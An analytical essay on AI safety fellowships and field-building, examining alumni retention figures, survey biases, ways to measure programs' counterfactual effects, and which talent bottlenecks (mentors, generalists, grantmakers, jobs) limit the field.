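The best earlier evidence is MATS's survey of participants in its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% said they were working on alignment or on ways of controlling AI systems. About 35 had a job or internship doing this, and 21 were doing independent research.

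Roughly 85 people didn't reply. The result for the whole group depends on what they were doing:

| Share of non-respondents still in the field | Share of all alumni still in the field |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely. For 80% of all these alumni to have stayed, those who didn't answer the survey would have had to stay at a slightly higher rate than those who did. People whose careers are going well are usually more willing to describe them, so the true figure was probably somewhat below 78%.

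The survey's definition of staying is also generous, because it includes independent researchers. Without them, the rate among respondents falls from 78% to 49%. Some independent researchers have good grants and prefer to work alone, while others are waiting for a job. One respondent had applied for AI safety positions for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

Only one respondent, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities. MATS knew of two more, who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their work as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work.

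In a smaller follow-up, 18 of the 36 fellows who continued their research in a four-month extension of MATS in 2024 told MATS what they were doing about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. The share of respondents still in the field is therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether those doing some safety-related work count.

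MATS had also selected these fellows a second time, from 50 who applied for the extension. Almost all those who answered an earlier survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded, though one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were working on PhDs.

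### What is behind MATS's 80%?

In January 2026, MATS (2026) stated that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded organisations or research teams in the field. It didn't explain how it arrived at either number. MATS had given the same figures in its call for applications the previous autumn, but there they covered only alumni who graduated before 2025, and the 10% included only co-founders of start-ups that were still active.

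The cut-off date affects the share of alumni counted as working in the field. Of the 98 people in MATS's latest cohort at the time of that call, 75 were moving on to a six-month extension. Counting them as alumni working in the field would have raised the rate, even though they were still at MATS.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, left out the cut-off in a podcast interview the same month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said 80% of all 446 alumni had gone on to "permanent jobs" in AI safety, then added that some of them were independent researchers with grants. A grant for a few months of research is not a permanent job in the usual sense. He also said about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity.

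MATS's call for its autumn 2026 program has the same two percentages, again limited to people who graduated before 2025. If MATS recalculated them, the match is good evidence of retention, because it means the group lost almost nobody, on balance, over most of a year. But MATS is at least as likely to have reused the old numbers.

A survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered, does not settle where fellows go, because the unsigned analysis of it among MATS's selection studies contradicts itself. The table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range of 50–80% or more. The survey also mostly attracted engaged and successful alumni, according to the analysis.

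### Other fellowships

Other programs publish rates from 35% to 90%, but they count different things. Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired. Talos Network's funding appeal, *Support Talos*, counts moves into AI policy and safety. LASR Labs gives its figure in a call for applications, as does Constellation, which runs Astra, in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

| Fellowship | Published rate | What counts | Group |
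|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | Past cohorts |
| Talos | 70% | Moved into a role contributing directly to AI policy and safety | 58 of 83 alumni, 2022–2025 |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Went on to work in AI safety or security | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given |
| Astra | Over 80% | Now work full-time in AI safety | First cohort, size not given |

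Anthropic's rate is the lowest but probably the most reliable, because a company knows whom it has hired. It is also a minimum for the share of fellows who stayed in the field, since Anthropic says many others went to work on safety elsewhere. If nearly all of the program's 200 or so fellows had finished, the rate could mean about 70 hires.

LASR Labs' 90% could include people who took a job in the field and later left it. Astra's figure is more informative about whether people stay, because it describes what they are doing now, and the first cohort has had the longest time to leave. Talos is the only one of the four to publish both the number of successes and the number of alumni. However, its appeal doesn't make clear whether the successes include people on the six-month paid placements that Talos arranges for its best fellows.

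ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported, along with their employers, instead of giving a rate. Such lists show that good outcomes are possible, but they omit most fellows and go out of date. One of the 27 is listed as working at GovAI, while a profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

### Fellowship after fellowship

Clay's dataset is more reliable on how many people do several fellowships, because counting them doesn't require judging which jobs count as AI safety. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before the program that put them in the dataset, 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, and some did both. The real numbers are probably higher, because people often leave less selective programs off their profiles and current fellows haven't had time to start another.

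The pattern differs between programs. These are the six with the most profiles:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did a fellowship before | Did a fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, since none of the nine programs is meant to be much more advanced than the others. Some readers saw nothing wrong with repeat fellowships. One compared them to a student's internships at several companies before graduating. Another described a fellowship as mentoring and money for changing careers, and thought it natural that some people need about three months of this and others six.

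The lengths of the programs support these readers' view. Someone who spends 10 weeks at ERA and then 12 at MATS does two fellowships in 22 weeks, while a MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension trains for about 38 weeks but does only one. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension, so MATS may have the lowest rate of later fellowships in the table because its extension serves as a second fellowship. In 2024, fellows told MATS that the main program, then 10 weeks long, was just long enough to build momentum, and that they needed the extension to finish publishable work.

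The order in which people take fellowships also looks more like progress than going in circles. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while MATS fellows were more likely to have done one before. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier stage than its reputation suggests. In policy, 13 people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, counting both directions.

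Other fellows probably return because they can't find a job. Some fellows in the 2024 extension considered rejoining MATS as their best realistic option, and most were worried about how few safety jobs there were. Their concern is consistent with MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025, which found that organisations were hiring very selectively. One of Clay's readers asked how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money and would do better with a grant, but nobody has counted them.

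Repeating a fellowship can help the fellow, but it takes a place that a newcomer could have had. Another reader of Clay's post found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, which would be 12 people in a cohort of 120. Whether this is wasteful depends on who would gain more from those places. A returning fellow might finish an important paper, while a newcomer might discover that they are good at research. To find out, programs could ask returning fellows whether they had turned down a job, and compare their later careers with those of people who did only one fellowship.

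### Two or three years later

Clay lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship among the questions the dataset could help answer. Most published figures combine people who finished recently with people who finished years ago, which can hide a steady loss of fellows over time.

Suppose a program had 40 fellows three years ago, 80 two years ago and 160 last year, and each year 10% of the alumni still in AI safety leave the field. Of the oldest cohort, 73% are still in the field, compared with 81% of the middle one and 90% of the newest. The combined figure is 85%, because the newest cohort is the largest. If the program kept doubling in size, it could report 85% every year even though more than a quarter of each cohort left within three years.

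Independent researchers may be the least certain to stay, because they have to keep finding new grants. The 21 in the 2024 survey may have since joined safety organisations, started their own or left the field. MATS would learn more about retention by contacting the same 72 people again than by running another survey of whichever alumni choose to answer.

A program could also avoid missing answers by looking up every former fellow itself. BlueDot did this for its 2022 course, which was larger than a fellowship cohort. The program would need to record the date of each check and count jobs, grants, PhDs and further fellowships separately. Some people would still be hard to find, but the program could report how many it missed.

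Past rates may not apply to the much larger cohorts of 2026. Zurek expected at least 2,000 people to finish a fellowship that year. If 80% of them stayed, they would add at least 1,600 people to a field of roughly 1,100. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by about 25% a year, which would add fewer than 300. Some fellows will return to their degrees or do another fellowship before looking for a job, but the field would still have to grow several times faster than Kidd's estimate to employ 80% of them.

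## How much do the programs change careers?

A fellowship may have changed very few careers even if nearly all its alumni work in AI safety, because programs look for people who are already likely to enter the field. Some programs ask applicants about this directly. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS's summer 2026 application asked which AI safety courses people had taken and how long they had been engaged with the subject. MATS also scored how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking.

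*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) notes that 30% of the alumni who answered a MATS survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS. BlueDot tried to account for this by giving its 2022 course full credit for most of 20 careers instead of all 123.

A program also adds fewer people if some of its fellows take jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, which is called displacement. A rough formula allows for both problems:

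People added = placements × share who would not have entered anyway × share of those whose jobs would otherwise have stayed empty

Suppose 32 fellows find jobs, a quarter of them would not have entered the field without the fellowship, and half of that quarter took jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. The fellowship would then have added four people to the field (32 × 0.25 × 0.5).

Measuring displacement would require asking employers about their second choice. The closest attempt Thomas-Walters found was by 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where it had helped an organisation hire someone the organisation wasn't otherwise considering. These cases don't show how good the next candidate was.

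### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has surveyed people in and around the field twice. In autumn 2020 it sent a survey invitation to 242 people who were working on, or interested in, the risks it considered most important for the long-term future, including risks from AI and engineered diseases. It paid $200 to each of the 217 people who filled in the survey, which probably took about three hours.

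Open Philanthropy had asked advisers in each area to recommend people with especially promising careers. As a guide, it told advisers to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being shut out of the field.

The main question didn't mention any program. Respondents listed whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four most important items. Open Philanthropy told them to look beyond effective altruism, and many listed things like a supportive family or a generally altruistic mindset. Just under half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related communities.

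In 2023, the funder asked a similar question about the influences on people's current careers. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on the team responsible, published results from 329 people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People who put it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
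| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online alignment course later run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

In all, 60% named at least one program or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. She concludes that some fairly simple interventions reliably change careers substantially. If so, someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field could almost double their lifetime impact.

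Bergal also collected stories from nine people, whom she admits she partly cherry-picked. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was vague and a bit weird. In his second year at Cambridge, he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which introduced him to people working on AI safety. He nearly joined a trading firm, but did a year of safety internships instead and then took a job at Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

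Stories like these make it hard to believe that the programs have no effect, but they also show how difficult it is to divide the credit. Nanda mentions a summer program, a university group, the call and the internships. If he needed all four, missing any one would have kept him out of the field, and a funder who credited each with his career would count him four times.

### How far to trust the surveys

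Most respondents to the 2020 survey were already doing the work, or had impressed someone who was. Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey mainly covers success stories and provides little information about people who started on this path and then left it. This is a serious problem for Bergal's word "reliably", because to know whether a retreat reliably changes careers, the funder would also have to question attendees who carried on as before.

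The funder was also assessing its own grants. Bergal says the funder found some of the 2023 respondents through field-building organisations, and that people may have been primed to think of programs it funded. Her team tries to correct for some of this when using the data.

The 2020 survey shows that wording can greatly affect the answers. When respondents chose from a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, Open Philanthropy itself came first or second. When they gave their own answers, it came between 13th and 15th. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth picked something from the list over an influence they had earlier put in their own top four. The open question is therefore better, although respondents still knew that Open Philanthropy was asking.

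Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey that didn't require an invitation, gives some support to the general pattern. Respondents most often credited personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups. The importance of groups and career advice is therefore probably not just a result of whom the funder invited. But like the funder's survey, this one asked people who were still involved.

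The low figures for MATS and the online course don't show that either was ineffective. In 2020, Open Philanthropy estimated that people took two to four years to go from first hearing of the ideas to being noticed by its advisers. The 2023 survey mainly reflected influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting and had few alumni, so six people naming it may even be a good result.

The figure for university groups may also depend on a few campuses. In 2020, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact that respondents credited to all groups, including those outside universities. A group started elsewhere in 2026 may not do as well.

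### What the 25% leaves out

The figure of 25% is the share of respondents who credited a university group. A group organiser would want to know the share of members who enter the field, which is a different number:

Share of members who enter = (share of entrants who were members × number of entrants) ÷ number of members

Suppose 400 people have entered the field, and 100 of them (25%) were members of university groups. If the groups had 1,000 members altogether, 10% of members entered the field. If they had 20,000, only 0.5% did. A survey of the 400 entrants would show the same 25% in both cases.

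Neither rate is an effect, because some members would have entered without a group. To find the effect, an organiser would need to know what happened to similar students who didn't have one:

| | Small groups of keen students | Large groups of casual students |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Members who entered the field | 100 (10%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Entry rate among similar students without a group | 9% | 0.1% |
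| Members who would have entered anyway | 90 | 20 |
| People the groups added | 10 | 80 |

In this invented example, the large groups have one-twentieth of the conversion rate but add eight times as many people, so a funder who chose by conversion rate would make the wrong choice.

### Three ways to measure an effect

All three methods compare people who got into a program with similar people who didn't.

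The most convincing way to measure a program's effect on careers is a lottery. Suppose 100 applicants meet a fellowship's standard, and the organisers draw 50 names. Two years later, 40 of the winners and 30 of the losers work in AI safety. Since only chance separated the two groups, the difference of 20 percentage points is an estimate of the fellowship's effect. By that estimate, the fellowship added about 10 people to the field, though it could truthfully advertise that 80% of its alumni work there.

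With groups this small, the confidence interval would run from about 2 to 38 points. Combining five such lotteries would narrow it to about 12 to 28 points.

If selectors can't reliably rank the strongest applicants, as MATS's records suggest, luck already decides some places without a lottery. A lottery can still seem unfair to a strong applicant who loses. One reader of Thomas-Walters's post suggested explaining the lottery in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing that they had qualified.

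The second method, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Later, 85% of those admitted and 25% of those rejected work in the field. Most of that gap of 60 percentage points might come from differences in ability and commitment. If the rate is 70% among people who scored 80 or 81 and 60% among those who scored 78 or 79, the program's effect near the cut-off is probably closer to 10 percentage points.

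Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff works only if the two groups are nearly alike. Thomas-Walters cites a comparison of a senior researcher's early and later opinions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If early judgements are that uncertain, a difference of a point or two in application scores probably means little.

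Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off also measures the effect only on people near it. Someone who has rated hundreds of applications for ML4Good's bootcamps said that the last person admitted was about as good as the first person rejected, but that the bootcamp was mostly for its best three participants, who might achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a program could do little for people near the cut-off and still be worthwhile.

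The third method is to follow a waiting list, such as the one MATS kept in summer 2026. When someone turns down a place, the next person on the list gets it, and an evaluator can compare that person's career with the careers of people just below them. Some of those people will go to LASR Labs or Astra instead, so the comparison would show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives. That is useful to someone deciding whether to fund MATS, but it doesn't show what the field would lose without any fellowships.

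Each method also needs a measure of speed. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the program's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, including people who might have entered without it. In the alumni survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. If fellows and rejected applicants all found jobs within three years, but the fellows found them a year sooner, a single check at three years would show no effect. Recording when each person started work would show the difference.

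None of these methods settles whether participants displace other candidates. In the lottery example, suppose employers had exactly 70 jobs for the 100 applicants, with or without the fellowship. Without it, each group would have taken about 35. If the fellowship helped its 50 winners take 40, the losers would get the other 30. The groups would still differ by 20 percentage points, even though the fellowship had added no one to the field.

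### Near misses in science

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists whose proposals for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored just above the funding line with those who just missed it. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But the near-miss scientists who carried on later did better, on average, than those who had narrowly won funding.

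There are two possible explanations for this. Failure may have made people work harder or improve their ideas, or the near-miss group may have looked better because its weaker scientists gave up after a rejection while equally weak scientists with grants stayed. Wang, Jones and Wang tried to test the second explanation by removing the weakest narrow winners until the two groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near-miss group still did better, so they concluded that failure itself had probably helped.

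A later study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, supports the second explanation. It repeated the analysis with about 110,000 applications to 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among people who applied for a second grant, those who had narrowly missed the first were again cited more between the two applications than those who had narrowly won it. The difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone near the funding cutoff, whether or not they had applied again.

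A study of AI safety fellowships could easily make the same mistake by comparing fellows with rejected applicants who later found safety jobs. This would leave out everyone who had given up. The fellowship might look useless, or even harmful, because the rejected applicants who remained were unusually determined.

In the same data, 26% of the scientists who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of the unsuccessful applicants. Among the 1,699 applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Most of the larger gap came from differences between the applicants, so a simple comparison of the two groups is misleading.

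Early winners got more later grants mainly because they were more likely to apply again. For an applicant of average quality, the researchers estimated the chance of applying again within five years at 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. This complicates any comparison with rejected applicants, including one based on a lottery. If rejection discourages people, part of the gap between winners and losers is harm to the losers, who might have done better if the program had never existed.

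### Has anyone tried this in AI safety?

No one appears to have published a controlled study of an AI safety talent program. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and Astra. None had published results with a comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants or assigned places at random. Programs that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on asking participants about it. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

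As early as 2014, 80,000 Hours said in *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* that it might run a randomised trial. It had found just over 100 people who had changed their career plans, but had trouble separating the effects of its articles, coaching and events. *EA market testing (public)*, a project from around 2023, planned to help university effective altruism groups test ways of attracting and keeping members, but reports no results from those tests.

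The closest completed trials are in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, published in 2021 by Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to work on helping animals. The organisation randomly invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour advice call and 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course, and sent the rest an apology.

After six months, people invited to either service reported more promising changes than the control groups on most measures, though not in their attitudes. Animal Advocacy Careers treats this as tentative evidence that both services work. However, more people in the control groups failed to answer the second survey, which could have created a difference by itself. When Rethink Priorities analysed the data differently, the effects were about the same size but none was statistically significant.

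The organisation also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7 to 13 months after they applied. The results looked promising and didn't depend on who answered a survey, but it was early to expect people to have changed careers. The trials give some reason to think that career advice can help, and they show that a small organisation can run a lottery. They provide little evidence about a paid, full-time fellowship in another field.

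Thomas-Walters also mentions a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared changes in people who attended an EAGx conference with changes in people who didn't. They didn't use admission decisions to form the groups, so people who chose to attend may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later involvement.

Kidd doubts that a lottery at MATS would be worthwhile. The mentors are volunteers who want to work with the best applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. The most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times but never published the evaluations, so the funder may know more than the public does.

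These objections don't apply to a study of past applicants. Thomas-Walters proposes using the application scores that programs already hold and looking up who was working full-time in AI safety 18 months after the decision. Several programs would have to combine their data, since most have too few people near the cut-off. They would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the records. Programs should register the outcomes and analysis before anyone sees the data, so that they don't publish only flattering results.

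This would be more complicated for MATS, which has no single cut-off because mentors make their own rankings. The larger study of research grants had a similar problem and identified the people close to the cut-off in other ways. After Thomas-Walters's post, ML4Good published an assessment of its own bootcamps and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

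## Which stage holds the field back?

A controlled study could show that a fellowship changes careers, but it wouldn't show whether the field needs more fellows. That depends on where the bottleneck is, since wider recruitment achieves little if the next stage has no room. Some field-builders think the field has too few senior people to supervise juniors, while others point to a lack of generalists, security specialists, grantmakers or jobs.

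Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on about three years of posts and documents, concludes that the shortage differs by type of work. Technical research has plenty of juniors but too few senior people. Operations and field-building lack candidates who know AI safety well. Zurek found almost no recent public information about what employers need for policy jobs.

Zurek also warns that many sources are old, unpublished or anecdotal. The fullest public account of hiring in governance dates from 2023, and some claims about senior operations staff rest on five unpublished interviews. The section on grantmakers relies heavily on Coefficient Giving's own staff, and the other sections rely heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd. Several posts that agree may therefore draw on the same few people. Zurek had been around the field for only four months and asked readers to report mistakes.

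### Too few people to supervise juniors

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that technical organisations were short of senior people who could mentor others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and most juniors don't qualify.

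Suppose a senior researcher has six hours a week for mentoring and each junior needs three, so she can take two juniors. If a research manager takes over planning and progress meetings, and each junior then needs an hour and a half of the senior researcher's time, she can take four. Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so some people who would make average researchers could contribute more as research managers. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described "amplifiers", a group that includes research managers, as the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

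BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers in research, policy and communications struggled to find people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. This supports Teichman, although the two may have spoken to some of the same organisations.

Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. He also found exceptions among larger organisations, some of which had people available to supervise more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

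### Too few generalists

The first argument that the field is short of generalists is that entry programs offer few places for them. In 2026, only about seven fellowships prepared people for work other than research. They had around 300 places in total, compared with more than 2,000 in research fellowships. Someone who is a good researcher but an outstanding organiser may fail to get into a research fellowship and conclude that the field has no use for them.

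The same programs also influence who later becomes a manager. Employers often treat a research fellowship as evidence that someone cares about AI risk. Experienced managers from technology companies may struggle to provide such evidence, so the field could end up with managers whose main talent is research.

One person with long hiring experience disagreed that this was a mistake. Given only those two candidates, they would choose the researcher, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities.

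Job advertisements give some support to the other side. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% listed management as a main skill and only 9% listed research. But the board labels only the most important skills for each job, so many of the posts that didn't list research may still have required some technical knowledge.

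How much an outsider needs to learn depends on the job. According to Zurek's review, organisations can usually hire from other fields for finance and legal work, but program management requires decisions about what matters in AI safety. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* (2026) thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks. A reader who had run an AI safety organisation doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring.

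That study draws on only seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Its authors also acknowledge a bias, because they were trying to move into generalist jobs. One leader they interviewed reported no serious shortage, having filled the last difficult operations post through a referral. Most of the others had the most trouble finding senior professionals with experience outside the field. Zurek likewise heard that employers filling senior operations jobs mostly had to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in the mission. The generalist shortage therefore overlaps with the shortage of senior researchers.

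### Security specialists and grantmakers

Security has the clearest gap between jobs and training. Information security was a main skill in 19% of all the job advertisements Zurek analysed, and in 49% of the 645 at AI companies. Yet Zurek found very few programs that prepare people for this work. The advertisements don't show how long the posts stayed empty. Companies can also hire from the ordinary security industry, so the field may not have to train these people itself. AI systems that find software vulnerabilities could raise or lower demand for security staff, and Zurek asks for a forecast.

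Grantmaking involves far fewer people. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The organisation often hired fewer people than planned and had extended its latest deadline because too few people applied.

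The post advertised those jobs, and readers challenged it. Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, said he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also described a pattern in which organisations plead for staff, thousands of people apply, and the organisations want none of them. Muehlhauser replied that his team had hired several people straight from university who did well, but could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. A lack of supervision therefore contributes to the grantmaker shortage too.

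Another reader estimated that there were about 28 AI safety workers per grantmaker, which didn't seem like too many to handle. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that the comparison should include people who could work in the field if someone funded them. The team also spent much of its time finding founders and helping them start new organisations, which takes longer than judging an application.

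80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that limited capacity could delay the use of new money for years, though it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. *What's wrong with grantmaking* puts more of the blame on the process. Applicants have to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and offer to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. If other people did the first two jobs, the grantmaker would only have to decide whether an applicant could carry out the plan, and existing staff might get through more applications.

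### Too few jobs

To a junior researcher, the obvious shortage is of jobs. The 80,000 Hours job board carried about 1,200 advertisements a year, and roughly 520 of them listed research as a main skill. At that rate, if 2,000 to 2,500 people finish fellowships in 2026, there would be four or five fellows for each research advertisement, not counting other applicants.

This comparison is rough because some fellows return to their degrees, some organisations hire without advertising, and one advertisement can cover several posts. The yearly average also includes 2023, when the field was smaller. But these problems would have to be very large to turn the surplus of fellows into a shortage.

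Money doesn't seem to be the main limit on new jobs. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Someone still has to approve the grants, found the organisations and manage the staff. A shortage of jobs may therefore result from a shortage of people to do this work. Founders could be part of that shortage, but Zurek found no solid evidence either way.

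### Hundreds of applicants for an empty post

People who run talent programs report that advertisements for generalist jobs can attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer people who meet the core requirements, while research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. This evidence is anecdotal, and the people reporting it were about to launch a residency for generalists, but other employers have described similar problems.

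Suppose 300 people apply for one post and the employer hires nobody. The simplest explanation is that few applicants have the skills the job requires. Perhaps only two qualify, and both take other offers.

A shortage of supervision could produce the same result with much better applicants. Perhaps 40 of them could do the job after six months of regular guidance, but only three could do it alone from the first week. An employer with nobody to provide the guidance will reject the other 37.

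The employer may also be unable to tell who is good. Suppose 30 of the 300 could do the job, and a selection test passes 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. The test leaves 24 capable people and 54 others, so fewer than a third of the remaining candidates are capable. A second, equally accurate and independent test raises that share to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%, but together the three tests reject about half of the capable people. An organisation that can't run three tests, or is afraid of making a bad hire, might leave the post empty.

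Teichman found that employers deal with this uncertainty by relying on people they trust. The strongest signal was having worked with a candidate or knowing someone reliable who had. A bad hire does more harm when supervisors are scarce, so the shortage makes employers more cautious about candidates they are unsure about, which hurts those without contacts most. *AI safety is maturing* adds that AI-written applications have made it harder to see who can think clearly, and that employers don't agree on what to look for. Some put commitment to the mission first and others professional skill, so the same applicant can be a strong candidate at one organisation and fail the first screen at another.

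One frustrated applicant, replying to Muehlhauser, accused organisations of encouraging hopeless applications to look selective. The applicant guessed that every post attracted at least 10 qualified people. Employers could test that guess by publishing how many applicants met their standard, how many offers they made and why people declined.

Other data would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What hiring records would show | What an experiment would show |
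|---|---|---|
| Mismatch of skills | Few applicants pass a realistic work test, and employers compete for the same people | Most rejected applicants still struggle after months of good supervision |
| Shortage of supervision | Many applicants do well with some guidance, but few do well alone | An organisation that adds a manager can fill more junior posts |
| Noisy hiring | Reviewers often disagree about the same applicant | Many rejected applicants do as well in a work trial as those the employer preferred |
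| Too few jobs | Posts fill quickly and leave strong candidates without offers | An organisation with money for extra posts fills them from its existing list |

Work trials would be a practical way to collect some of this evidence. A few of the organisations Teichman interviewed suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, though they would get less research done. If the organisations included some people they would normally reject, they could check whether their screening worked. Others wanted longer assessments, because a three-month fellowship often didn't show whether someone could work independently.

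The explanations can all be true at once, and a field-wide average could hide the differences between them. An organisation that fills its posts through referrals may see no shortage until someone leaves.

### What employers want and what the field needs

Most of this evidence comes from employers describing the people they want to hire. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), for example, 38 leaders described whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. Their answers are useful to job-seekers but don't show which additional person would do most to reduce the risks from AI.

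An experienced researcher is valuable to almost any employer, but hiring her from another safety organisation leaves that organisation with a vacancy. Training a junior researcher might do more for the field, although the organisation that pays for it may lose the person to a competitor. Surveys may also understate the need for founders, because organisations that don't yet exist can't answer them.

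MATS found a similar difference in the 31 interviews behind *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which divides researchers and the people who support them into three types. Iterators run experiments within an established line of research, Connectors develop new lines, and Amplifiers manage or communicate the work of others. Large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised Amplifiers.

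In late 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but Teichman argued that training people who could set new research agendas might be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A training program that follows employers' current wishes therefore risks preparing people for jobs that will have changed by the time they finish. Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, though he thought the three types were still useful.

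### AI agents and junior researchers

AI agents could change those jobs quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
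|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase in success rates since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

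A junior researcher might otherwise do many of these tasks. Suppose her week consists of 10 four-hour tasks. She gives them all to an agent, spends an hour checking each result, and redoes the 54% that fail. The week's work now takes about 32 hours instead of 40. If her organisation has a fixed list of experiments, it needs about a fifth fewer juniors. If it has more good ideas than people to test them, each junior can do about a quarter more work.

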